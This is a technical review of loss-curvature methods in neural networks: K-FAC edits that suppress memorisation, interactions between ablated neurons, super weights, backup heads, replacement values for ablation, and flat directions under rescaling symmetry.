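Merullo and colleagues also measured how strongly different inputs activate the flat and sharp directions. At layer 22, memorised text produced 23% stronger activations than ordinary text did along the flattest half of the directions, while ordinary text produced 26% stronger activations along the sharpest tenth. In the edited layers, arithmetic showed a pattern similar to memorised text, and logical reasoning showed one similar to ordinary text. The comparison uses only the input side of each matrix, so it shows how strongly inputs activate the flat directions but not how much the model's answers depend on them.

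### Mislabelled photographs

Random labels give a cleaner definition of memorisation, because no general rule can predict them. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with 86 million weights on ImageNet after assigning random labels to 10% of the training images. They then edited the feed-forward blocks of its first and last layers, this time keeping 75% of the curvature.

| | Random labels reproduced | True labels given for the same images | Validation accuracy |
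|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| K-FAC edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| Singular-value truncation | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

The classifier therefore contained most of the information needed to label these images correctly, but the memorised labels had been overriding it. A classifier trained without random labels reached 77.2% on the validation images, so the K-FAC edit recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to the bad labels. The K-FAC edit clearly did better than truncation here.

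### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier research linked memorised examples to high curvature of the loss on individual examples, whereas K-FAC estimates the curvature of the loss averaged over many examples.

Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 examples, and the loss on each has curvature 100 along a private direction that affects no other example. Each private direction then has curvature 100/1,000 = 0.1 in the average loss. A shared direction along which every example has curvature 1 also has curvature 1 in the average loss. A private direction therefore has a hundred times the curvature of the shared direction for its own example, but a tenth of it in the average loss.

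Suppose the weights have a component of 0.2 along each of these directions. Removing the shared component raises every example's loss by ½ × 1 × 0.2² = 0.02. Removing one private component raises one example's loss by 2 and the average by only 0.002. But removing all 1,000 private components raises the average by 2, because every example loses its own. The edit can avoid harming performance on ordinary text only if most text doesn't depend on private directions. For example, if the 1,000 memorised examples were part of a million, removing all their private components would raise the average by just 0.002.

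Private directions become flat in the Fisher matrix, which K-FAC approximates, because averaging divides each example's contribution by the number of examples. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel in the average, but contributions to the Fisher matrix can't cancel, because no example contributes negative curvature.

Memorised text may also look flat because the model is more confident on it. When two tokens compete with probabilities p and 1 − p, the Fisher curvature contains the factor p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the model becomes certain. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, found that the gap between the top two logits in Pythia-2.8B averaged 8.8 on memorised text and 2.0 on other text. If those were the only two tokens, p(1 − p) would be about 0.00015 for memorised text and 0.10 for other text. A direction that changed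 the logits equally on both kinds of text would then have nearly 700 times less curvature on memorised text.

This effect disappears if the move is long enough, because the loss climbs steeply once the gap has closed. One could separate confidence from rarity by ranking the directions with the function-matching loss, whose curvature doesn't contain the factor p(1 − p).

The claim that memorised examples are individually sharp rests partly on two studies, by Garg and colleagues and by Ravikumar and colleagues, that measured curvature with respect to the input, such as the pixels of an image, rather than the weights. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that, in the image generators it studied, input curvature averaged over the training set tracked memorisation during training, but the curvature at a single image did not indicate how often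 the model copied that image.

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) added new facts to language models along flat directions instead of removing those directions. It restricted each training step to directions with low K-FAC curvature. The models learned the facts and lost less than 1% of their general abilities on average. This shows that flat directions can hold facts, but not that ordinary training stores them there.

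### A test with exact curvature

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the edit on networks small enough for them to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to the CIFAR-10 photographs and trained an image classifier until it classified every training example correctly.

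In the first layer, keeping only the 45 sharpest directions left accuracy on photographs near its maximum but reduced accuracy on the noise images to below 30%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on K-FAC's approximation. In the last layer, however, accuracy on photographs and the noise images rose together as more directions were kept, so no cutoff separated them.

The choice of data for the Fisher matrix also mattered when Bernstein and colleagues instead gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. In one of the later layers, the edit separated wrong labels from right ones well only if they computed the matrix from correctly labelled images. Across the whole network, using the full training set removed the separation almost entirely. With a language model, it would be hard to exclude memorised text from the sample in the same way, although a random sample contains little of any one passage.

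They also measured how much each image contributes to the curvature along each direction. Photographs dominated the sharp directions and noise images the flat ones, as expected from the averaging argument. But mislabelled photographs contributed the same share across the whole spectrum. Averaging alone therefore doesn't explain why the edit removes wrong labels, as it also did in Merullo and colleagues' image classifier.

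The noise images evidently share some of their sharp directions. Removing the nine sharpest directions of one noise image's Fisher matrix cut average accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, but left accuracy on training photographs at 100%. Shared directions can still be flat on average. If all 500 noise images had curvature 100 along the same direction, they would add only about 1 to the average curvature over 50,500 images.

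A linear model shows how deleting flat components can improve accuracy on new data. Bernstein and colleagues fit n training examples by least squares, using r informative features and d features of pure noise. Some labels are wrong, and the fit uses the noise features to reproduce them. Deleting the noise features' coefficients afterwards lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

σ²d / (n − r − d − 1)

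where σ² is the total variance of the label noise. With r = 10 and d = 100, this is 0.11σ² for 1,000 examples and 1.12σ² for 200, so the benefit is largest when data is scarce.

In this model, the curvature along a feature's coefficient equals the feature's variance, which is 1 for the noise features. An informative feature is distinguishable from the noise only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)), or about 1.3 with 1,000 examples. Below that threshold, deleting flat directions also deletes useful information, so whether the edit helps depends on how much of the flat part is noise.

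Bernstein and colleagues found a similar benefit in small transformers that infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. These networks first learned to handle new rules and later memorised the rules in their training set. Deleting flat components from one feed-forward block restored about half of the performance on new rules that the networks had lost since their peak. The same edit in any other block made the networks worse on both new and memorised rules.

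### Flat directions or general fragility

Ranking abilities by how much one edit harms them doesn't show that the edit removed the parts responsible for them, because some abilities, such as reciting memorised text, break easily under any damage. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro switched off 396 of the 1,024 attention heads in Pythia-2.8B, choosing heads that the model could do without on a sample of Wikipedia text. The number of memorised 32-token continuations it reproduced fell from 20,000 to 2,875, while perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 7.6 to 7.3. Switching off the same number of random heads reduced the count to 4,326 but raised perplexity to 18.3. A fall in recitation is therefore weak evidence of targeted removal unless the model's performance on ordinary text remains largely intact.

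Arithmetic is also fragile. Watts and colleagues rounded the weights of OLMo-2 1B to 4 bits, which doesn't target flat directions. Merullo and colleagues report results for the 7B model on four of the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score kept after K-FAC edit (7B) | Score kept after 4-bit rounding (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 98% | 97% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 89% | 92% |
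| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 83% | 91% |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 66% | 49% |

The order is the same in both columns, even though the models differ in size. Rounding hurt math performance more than the K-FAC edit did.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, found such an order much more widely. They damaged eight language models by applying random noise, deleting weights, silencing neurons and removing layers, and also used two pruning methods and one rounding method. On 16 short-answer tasks, the orders in which abilities failed under different kinds of random damage to the same model had a median correlation of 0.90. The order under pruning and rounding correlated at 0.875 with the order under random damage. Rare facts failed before common ones, and sums of more numbers failed before shorter sums. Both trends resemble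 Merullo and colleagues' findings.

Wang and Bagci also warn that guessing can make multiple-choice tasks look robust. In this case, the contrast remains after subtracting the score expected from guessing. With that correction, the share of the MMLU-Pro math score that remained after the K-FAC edit falls from 67% to about 44%, assuming ten options per question, while the share for true-or-false expressions rises from 106% to 118%.

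General fragility doesn't explain everything. Long-form tasks did not reliably follow Wang and Bagci's order, and GSM8K answers include written reasoning. BalancedSubnet also raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit, but it kept 90% of the GSM8K score, while the K-FAC edit kept 66%. Edits that do similar damage on ordinary text can therefore differ in how much they harm math. Random damage would also not be expected to improve an image classifier's validation accuracy by almost five points.

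Singular-value truncation, which does not use curvature, suppressed recitation in the 7B model about as well as the K-FAC edit. It deletes the components with the smallest singular values, so it changes the weights as little as possible for a given reduction in rank. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the singular vectors with the largest singular values may line up with the sharp directions, but they did not measure the overlap. Their benchmark tables compare the K-FAC edit only with BalancedSubnet, so it is unclear whether truncation would also spare reasoning and hurt arithmetic.

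The experiment lacks a control that randomly damages the same six matrices until perplexity reaches 22.8. If recitation, facts and arithmetic then fell by similar amounts, the results would be little evidence about flat directions in particular. Deleting random K-FAC components with the same total squared size would also test whether the distance the weights moved explains the damage.

### Memorised sums or precise machinery

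Arithmetic might depend on flat directions because the model has memorised individual sums, much as it memorises passages, or because it calculates with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Either would produce directions that look flat on average text, and Merullo and colleagues do not determine which is correct.

There are more than 65 million ordered ways to choose four two-digit numbers, so a model that adds them correctly is probably combining steps rather than recalling whole answers, though each step could still rely on a memorised sum. In Wang and Bagci's experiments, addition became more fragile with each extra number, as one would expect if every step could go wrong.

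Goodfire suggests training useful abilities back in after the edit, but results from removing whole layers, a more drastic kind of damage, are discouraging. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), this cut average accuracy on simple arithmetic to 29%, and one model had not recovered after nearly 100 billion tokens of further training. This is some evidence against the idea that models store arithmetic as a plain table of memorised sums, which should be easy to relearn. But removing layers, unlike the K-FAC edit, also leaves the model with fewer steps in which to calculate.

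The training method also affects how fragile a model's arithmetic is. Watts and colleagues used SAM, an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss, in the later part of OLMo-2 1B's pretraining. The resulting model kept 83% of its GSM8K score after 4-bit rounding, compared with 49% after ordinary training.

Because OLMo-2's training text is public, one could count how often each two-digit sum appears in it and compare the counts with the sums that the edited model gets wrong. If the model mostly fails on rare sums, regardless of their digits, that would suggest it had relied on memorised answers. If the errors instead depend on the steps of the calculation, such as whether a digit has to be carried, the edit more likely damaged the model's ability to calculate.

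## Removing single weights and small groups

Deleting a large set of components shows their combined effect but not how much each one contributes. Removing them one at a time doesn't establish each one's contribution either, because the separate effects often don't add up to the combined effect.

### Why the effects do not add up

At a minimum of the loss, removing weights i and j together costs about

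½Hᵢᵢwᵢ² + ½Hⱼⱼwⱼ² + Hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ

The first two terms are the changes in loss from each removal alone. The last term is the interaction, which can have either sign. Any gradient left after training does not affect the interaction, because the linear terms add up.

Every entry of the Hessian of the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − t)² is 1. If t = 2 and both weights are 1, removing either one raises the loss by 0.5, but removing both raises it by 2. If t = 0 and the weights are 1 and −1, removing either one again raises the loss by 0.5, but removing both leaves it unchanged because they had cancelled out.

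The second-order formula can badly underestimate the interaction when either of two parts is enough to produce the right answer. Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 3w₁ + 3w₂ − 2 logits and both weights are 1. Removing either weight reduces the lead from 4 to 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both reduces it to −2, which makes the answer wrong. Anyone who removed the weights separately and measured accuracy would conclude that neither matters.

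Removing one weight raises the cross-entropy loss by 0.30 and removing both raises it by 2.11, so the interaction is 1.52. The Hessian term Hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ predicts only 0.16 of this, because the loss is nearly flat at a lead of 4 and becomes steep only as the lead disappears.

Larger groups have higher-order interactions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits a group's joint effect exactly into single effects, pair interactions, triple interactions and so on. A triple interaction is the joint effect of three parts minus their single effects and pair interactions.

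### A few neurons that a model cannot lose together

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for small groups of neurons whose removal would ruin a language model. A neuron here is one number in a layer's activations, and masking it means setting it to zero on every input. This has the same effect as zeroing the weights that produce it.

One study added random noise to the embedding of a 30-token text 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. It then masked neurons from the top of the ranking down until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. Most of these neurons were in the down projection, the last matrix of a feed-forward block, and in the outer layers.

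Masking three neurons was enough to stop a 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek distilled into Llama from naming the capital of France. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with the first neuron masked, 0.46 with two masked, and 0.000005 with all three masked. In the last case, 30,697 other tokens ranked higher.

For two smaller models, Qin and colleagues measured perplexity after masking every subset of the four critical neurons.

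| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

These figures are enough to calculate the interactions. In the 1B model, masking all four neurons raises the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 11.4 nats. The four single effects add up to 0.09. Adding all the pair and triple interactions brings the total to 0.76, which would give a perplexity of about 38. The other 10.6 nats come from the four-way interaction, so no test on a smaller subset would have predicted the collapse.

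The results in the table fit redundancy better than the explanation Qin and colleagues suggest, that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others. Masking one neuron should break such a circuit, but any one of the four is nearly enough to keep the 1B model working.

The headline claim that a 72-billion-weight model's perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude combines results from two models. Masking three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised perplexity from 10 to 22,400, while the rise of more than 20 orders of magnitude, from 10 to 6 × 10²¹, was in Gemma-7B. The paper also counts 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5-72B, which can't be right if each neuron has thousands of incoming weights. The true number is probably several million, so three neurons are still a tiny fraction.

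These groups are closer to masks chosen by an adversary than to typical damage. In three models with 70 billion or more weights, masking up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only gradually.

### Super weights

Some single weights are also indispensable. Mengxia Yu and colleagues called them super weights and located them by looking for unusually large activations around the down projections. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the published super weights in five models. Removing two from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951 and lowered its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, from 61% to 27%. Removing a single weight from Mistral-7B made its perplexity too large to compute.

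They had no published positions for five other models, so they zeroed the two largest weights in those models' down projections. This had no measurable effect, although the largest weights in one Qwen model were bigger than OLMo-1B's. Removing a large weight can have little effect if its input is small. A weight w adds wx to its layer's output, where x is its input, and the curvature along w is proportional to x², so the formula for the increase in loss depends on the product wx.

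Those five models may still have super weights that the search missed. Qin and colleagues found small groups of critical neurons in versions of three of the five.

Subramanian and colleagues then tested whether such important weights are good ones to train. They trained only a chosen set of OLMo-1B's weights on 2,251 ARC-Easy questions and froze the rest.

| Trained part of OLMo-1B | Trained weights | Accuracy |
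|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% |
| Super weights | 100 | 25.3% |
| Super weights | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Super weights and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.6% |
| Random positions in the down projections | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA on the down projections | 1.31 million | 68.8% |

LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, so it changes all the entries together. Training only the super weights reduced accuracy to chance, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights improved it. The result for random weights comes from a single run.

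The paper makes two arguments that apply equally to the random positions. Its main explanation is that changing isolated weights breaks their relationship with the frozen weights around them, but the random positions were just as isolated. The second argument is that a few thousand coordinates cover almost none of the subspace in which fine-tuning takes place. Subramanian and colleagues accept that this second argument can't explain the collapse.

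Their third explanation does distinguish the two cases. If a weight's input is M times the typical size, its gradient is M times as large and its curvature M² times as large. An optimiser that divided the gradient by the curvature would take steps 1/M as long for this weight. AdamW, which they used, moves all weights by roughly similar amounts regardless of gradient size. A step of the same size on this weight changes the layer's output M times as much, and the quadratic term adds M² times as much to the loss, so a step that suits ordinary weights can be too long for this one.

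The size of each change relative to the weight matters less. Training changed the super weights by 8% on average, or about 0.017. Neighbouring weights are about 58 times smaller, so a change of 0.017 would be nearly five times the size of a typical neighbouring weight. If AdamW changed the weights at random positions by about the same amount, their relative changes were much larger, and accuracy still improved.

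The curvature explanation has weak direct support. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Subramanian and colleagues measured inputs 5 to 10 times the average size in most layers, which predicts curvature 25 to 100 times higher. But when they compared the curvature of candidate super weights with that of random weights, the median ratio was 0.86, though one candidate reached 74.5. They did not check whether removing the candidates damages the model, so some may not be super weights.

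The paper is also unclear about which 4,096 weights were trained in OLMo-1B. It describes a ranking by size in one place and the published positions in another, but only two positions are published for that model. Most of the weights must have been chosen some other way, probably by size. Training the same set without the two published weights would show whether those two cause the collapse. Lowering the learning rate a hundredfold would test whether the steps were too large.

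### Compensation by later layers

Removing a part can also change what the remaining parts do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They also found late feed-forward layers that lower the score of the model's top-ranked token.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda showed in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) how this opposition can look like repair. Suppose an early part of the model adds x to a logit, and a later part subtracts 0.7x in response to that part's output. Removing the early part also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

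They also identified normalisation as a cause. If a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, the result is (0.6, 0.8). If the 3 is set to 0 first, the result is (0, 1), so the second component grows from 0.8 to 1 even though its input is still 4.

Gong and colleagues studied backup heads in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. In a sentence where Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should predict "Mary". Three heads do much of the copying of her name. Removing all three reduced the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight known backup heads increased their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined.

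To find such backups, they measured how much removing each head changed the output, first in the intact model and then without the three main heads, and ranked the heads by the increase. A known backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Holding normalisation fixed raised the 94% to 98%, so rescaling doesn't account for these backups. They also proved that a fully dormant backup can look identical to a useless part when each part is measured only in the intact model.

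*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes instead that the compensating parts are active all along, so none of them has to detect the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu gradually weakened the neurons that carried four models' judgments of whether statements were true. Of 81 directions in later parts of the models, 52 opposed the signal from those neurons, and their opposition weakened roughly in proportion to the signal. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

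The two accounts are partly compatible. The backup heads that Gong and colleagues studied were already contributing before the removal, and their response grew as more of the main heads were removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both effects in Pythia-410M. As the model's first ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, were removed one by one, the backup response grew and the suppression of copying fell almost to zero. But cutting only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected backups did not reproduce the backup response, so a simple direct connection can't explain it.

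These results also apply to edits of the weights. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that projecting a direction out of one component's output matrix is exactly equivalent, on every input, to removing the part of the component's output along that direction.

### What to put in place of the removed part

Zero is only one possible replacement for an activation. Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and the loss is half the squared difference between the replacement and the original output.

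| Replacement | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.5 |
| Value from a random input | 1 |
| Mean value, 10 | 0.5 |

All three replacements discard information about which input the model is reading. Zero also gives later layers a value they do not normally receive. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a result, pruning with zeros required keeping more components to preserve performance than pruning with means.

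*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses gradient descent to find the constant that gives the lowest loss after the replacement. In the example this constant is the mean, but it can differ under another loss function. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, so the remaining damage measures how much worse the model does without the component's information. Any extra damage from using zero, the mean or a random value comes from feeding misleading values to the later layers.

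A weight w can similarly be replaced by its average contribution. If its input x has mean μ, one can set w to zero and add wμ to the layer's bias. If the loss has curvature s with respect to the layer's output, removing the weight alone increases the loss by ½sw² times the average of x², while removing it with the bias correction increases the loss by ½sw² times the variance of x. For an input with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1, the correction makes this increase 10,001 times smaller. Optimal Brain Surgeon would make this correction if the bias were among the weights it could adjust.

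Whether an activation is replaced with zero or with its mean matters for critical neurons and super weights. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work showing that very large activations tend to occur at fixed positions and stay nearly constant across inputs. If the critical neurons behave this way, replacing each with its mean at that position should do far less damage than setting it to zero. The collapse after zeroing would then show that the model depends on a particular constant, not that the neuron carries much information about the text. Qin and colleagues found the same collapse at 16, 32 and 64 bits, and argue from this that their neurons are not outliers in scale. That test rules out rounding as the cause but doesn't measure how large the activations are.

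Activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another chosen input, can lead to the opposite conclusion from removal about whether a part matters. In an example based on a construction by Khemais, two parts add up to a score whose sign decides the answer. Each part is 1 on the first input and −½ on the second, so the scores are 2 and −1. On the second input, removing either part leaves a score of −½ and the same answer, but replacing either part with its value from the first input gives ½ and reverses the answer.

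Khemais found a milder version of this in a trained network. Patching the output of one feed-forward layer changed 85% of the answers, but ablating the same layer's main directions left 57% of the answers correct.

### Opposite errors from one network

Two ablations of the same network can also produce opposite errors. Khemais trained small four-layer transformers to look up values in a list of three key–value pairs. A marker and a key followed the list. The marker indicated whether the key was written plainly or disguised by a fixed substitution, which the network had to undo before looking up the value.

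In one trained network, Khemais removed a single direction from an attention head. The network then treated plain keys as disguised 93% of the time, but still got 96% of disguised keys right. Removing that direction together with directions from the same layer's feed-forward block reversed the error. The network got 99.7% of plain keys right but read disguised keys literally 98% of the time.

The theory describes the network's choice by a score, which is positive when it reads the key literally and negative when it undoes the substitution. Consider a plain and a disguised input with the same right answer. If the parts simply add up, the scores after a removal are

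plain: m − q + ½r

disguised: m − q − ½r

Here m is the average of the two original scores, q is the average amount that the removal subtracts, and r is the difference between the inputs that remains afterward. A removal that erases the whole difference and subtracts nothing on average (q = r = 0) leaves both scores at m. The sign of m then determines which kind of key the network still reads correctly. Every such removal must produce the same error, so if two removals produce opposite errors, at least one of them did not meet both conditions.

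The first ablation came close to the ideal conditions, and its errors imply that m was negative. In the second, q had a magnitude of about 6.3, compared with 4.2 for m. If m was −4.2 and q was −6.3, a removal with r = 0 would move both scores to +2.1, and the network would read every key literally.

A shift of this kind can occur even when the parts add up perfectly. But the feed-forward block also takes the head's output as input, so removing the head changes what the block computes. Khemais derives a first-order approximation of this interaction. If the curvature is bounded, the approximation's error grows at most as the square of the removed output. Across 39 ablations of five networks, the additive model predicted the edited network's answers less well when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). A cutoff that had separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations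 failed for 9 of the 39, so a large interaction suggests that the additive prediction may be poor, but there is no reliable threshold.

Similar reversals appeared in a network trained on a second lookup task, but all of these networks are small and the tasks are artificial. The reversal in the first network would not have shown up in overall accuracy, because both edited versions get about half the answers right if plain and disguised keys are equally common.

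## What can change along flat directions

When a network moves along a flat direction, its loss or its outputs stay nearly constant on the data the experimenter measured. Its internal activations, its outputs on other inputs, and its response to further training may still change. Which of these can change depends on why the direction is flat.

### Why a direction can be flat

Some directions are flat because of an exact symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the output the same on every possible input. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling its incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Attention heads allow a wider range of changes. A head uses its queries and keys only to compute their dot products, so a matching change to the key matrix can cancel any invertible linear change to the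 query matrix. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that the value and output matrices form a similar pair.

Some designs remove part of this freedom. Many language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that in these models, a rotation of the queries and keys is a symmetry only if it rotates each pair separately. For a head with 128 coordinates, this cuts the number of independent rotations from 8,128 to 64. The value and output matrices keep all their independent rotations.

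A direction can also be flat because the network has capacity that the data doesn't use. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) calls a network degenerate if many settings of its weights implement the same function. Suppose two activations a₁ and a₂ are equal on every input in the data. Adding t to a neuron's weight from a₁ and subtracting t from its weight from a₂ then changes nothing on that data. Each such dependence gives every neuron in the next layer one free direction. But on a new input where a₁ and a₂ differ, the neuron's preactivation changes by t(a₁ − a₂). Two ReLU units that are active on exactly the same examples create similar freedom, which is lost on inputs that activate only one of them.

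Weight decay normally shrinks weight components that don't affect the network's behaviour on the training data. Moving the weights along these flat directions reintroduces those components, which may change the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Finally, the average loss can be flat along a direction that matters for only a few examples, as with the private directions of memorised text.

| Cause of flatness | Outputs on the measured data | Outputs on other data |
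|---|---|---|
| Exact symmetry | unchanged | unchanged |
| Unused capacity | unchanged | may change |
| Used only by rare inputs | change on a few examples | may change |

One can tell these cases apart by moving the network a short distance along the direction and recording the largest output change on any single example, first on the original data and then on very different inputs.

Exact symmetries probably account for only a small part of the flatness in trained networks. The three-bit memory networks that Huang and colleagues trained have tanh units, which don't allow rescaling. The networks' two bias vectors affect the output only through their sum, which gives 64 exactly free directions. But about 1,700 of the 4,611 Hessian eigenvalues were less than a ten-millionth of the largest one, and about 4,400 were less than a thousandth of it. The eigenvalues fell off smoothly, with no gap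 that would provide a natural cutoff for flatness.

### Changing the curvature without changing the function

In the 2010s, several research groups proposed that networks at flat minima perform better on new data. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that rescaling can make the same function look flat or sharp.

The smallest case is a network with one weight in each of two layers, whose output is w₂ReLU(w₁x). Suppose the training data is a single example with x = 1 and a target of 1. For positive weights, the loss is

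L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum and gives the same output for every x. These pairs have the form (α, 1/α), and the Hessian there is

[ 1/α², 1 ; 1, α² ]

The Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and α² + 1/α². At (1, 1), the top eigenvalue is 2 and its eigenvector lies halfway between the two axes. At (10, 0.1), the top eigenvalue is 100.01 and its eigenvector points almost exactly along w₂. Both points represent the same function, so the sharpness and the sharp direction depend on the parameters as well as the function.

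Dinh and colleagues study ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They prove that at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, the weights can be rescaled to make the top Hessian eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once. It can also raise the trace, so that a small random shift in the weights increases the loss more on average. The volume of the low-loss region doesn't distinguish flat minima from sharp ones either, because the equivalent weights extend without limit and the region around every such minimum has infinite volume.

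A lower top eigenvalue is therefore not enough to explain why one network generalises better than another, since rescaling could reverse which network has the lower value. Researchers have proposed flatness measures that do not depend on the scale of each layer, but *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling individual neurons can still change them.

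The objection matters more because ordinary training doesn't always leave paired matrices at similar scales. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, found that the norms of the query and key matrices in Pythia-410M drifted apart during pretraining, by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers. Rescaling a pair with a sixfold difference to equal norms would multiply the curvature within one matrix by 6 and divide it by 6 within the other, without changing any prediction.

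Deleting a weight is less vulnerable to this problem than ranking directions by curvature. In the example, the curvature along w₁ is 1 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1), but the Optimal Brain Damage formula ½hw² correctly predicts that deleting w₁ raises the loss by 0.5 at both points. Merullo and colleagues' K-FAC edit is also partly protected because it ranks components within one matrix, so multiplying the whole matrix by a constant would leave the ranking unchanged. Rescaling individual neurons could change the ranking, and repeating the edit after such a rescaling would show how much the result depends on scale.

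### Equivalent networks can train differently

Suppose the target in the two-weight example changes from 1 to 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, one gradient step from (1, 1) raises the output from 1 to 1.02, while one from (10, 0.1) raises it to 2.0002. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, so the difference is smaller, with outputs of 1.02 and 1.10.

Kim measured the effect in language models with 124 million weights. After 10,000 training steps, Kim rescaled pairs of matrices by factors that grew with depth, which changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001. Training then continued for 5,000 steps with a fresh AdamW optimiser. Over seven runs, the original models reached an average perplexity of 20.84 and the rescaled ones 24.62. Restoring equal norms at the restart and every 50 steps brought the rescaled models to 20.85.

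Unused capacity can also affect later training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied small networks that draw a picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. The networks came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred pictures by choosing among variants. In one test, they repeatedly trained a network to open and close a skull's mouth, using only part of the skull for training, and measured the damage to the rest of the picture.

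They then added neurons with outgoing weights near zero, so each network still produced its original picture. The widened networks forgot more during the same training, and forgetting increased with the number of added neurons. Networks that learned the same pictures by gradient descent also forgot more than the original Picbreeder networks. That comparison is harder to interpret because the two kinds of network differed in size and structure, and most of the training targets came from varying a weight in the Picbreeder networks. But the Picbreeder networks also forgot less on two targets made with an image editor.

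### Hessian Null Space Continuation

Huang and colleagues developed Hessian Null Space Continuation to travel far along flat directions and see what changes. Starting from a trained network, it repeats three operations:

1. Take a short step in a direction along which the function-matching loss has almost no curvature.
2. Repair the outputs with several gradient steps on that loss.
3. If the loss is still above a fixed ceiling, undo the move and try a shorter one.

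The method also updates the flat directions as the network's weights change. To steer the walk towards another goal, it shrinks the components of that goal's gradient along sharp directions, then follows the resulting gradient.

The two-weight example shows why repair is necessary even when the curvature is exactly zero. At (1, 1), the flat direction raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by equal amounts. After a move of length s, the product w₁w₂ is 1 − s²/2, so the loss is s⁴/8, which is 0.0000125 at s = 0.1 and 0.125 at s = 1. The loss rises because the minima lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 and a straight step leaves it. A repair step moves the weights back towards the curve, and the next flat step follows the new tangent.

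Repair does not always return the loss to its starting value. In one test with large steps on a memory network, the final task loss was 6.6 times its starting value without repair and 3.6 times with 12 repair steps after each move. Taking shorter steps along the flat directions worked better than adding more repair.

The trained memory networks stored the eight possible combinations of three bits as eight fixed points, patterns of activity that stay constant when the input stops. These points formed the corners of a cube in the space of activations. During an unsteered walk, all eight fixed points vanished, but accuracy stayed above 0.999. The activity instead kept drifting within eight separate regions, mostly in directions that don't affect the output.

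The change affected performance on unfamiliar inputs. When Huang and colleagues made the input pulses weaker than in training, the altered network began to fail before the original did. Stronger pulses also worsened the altered network's performance but not the original's.

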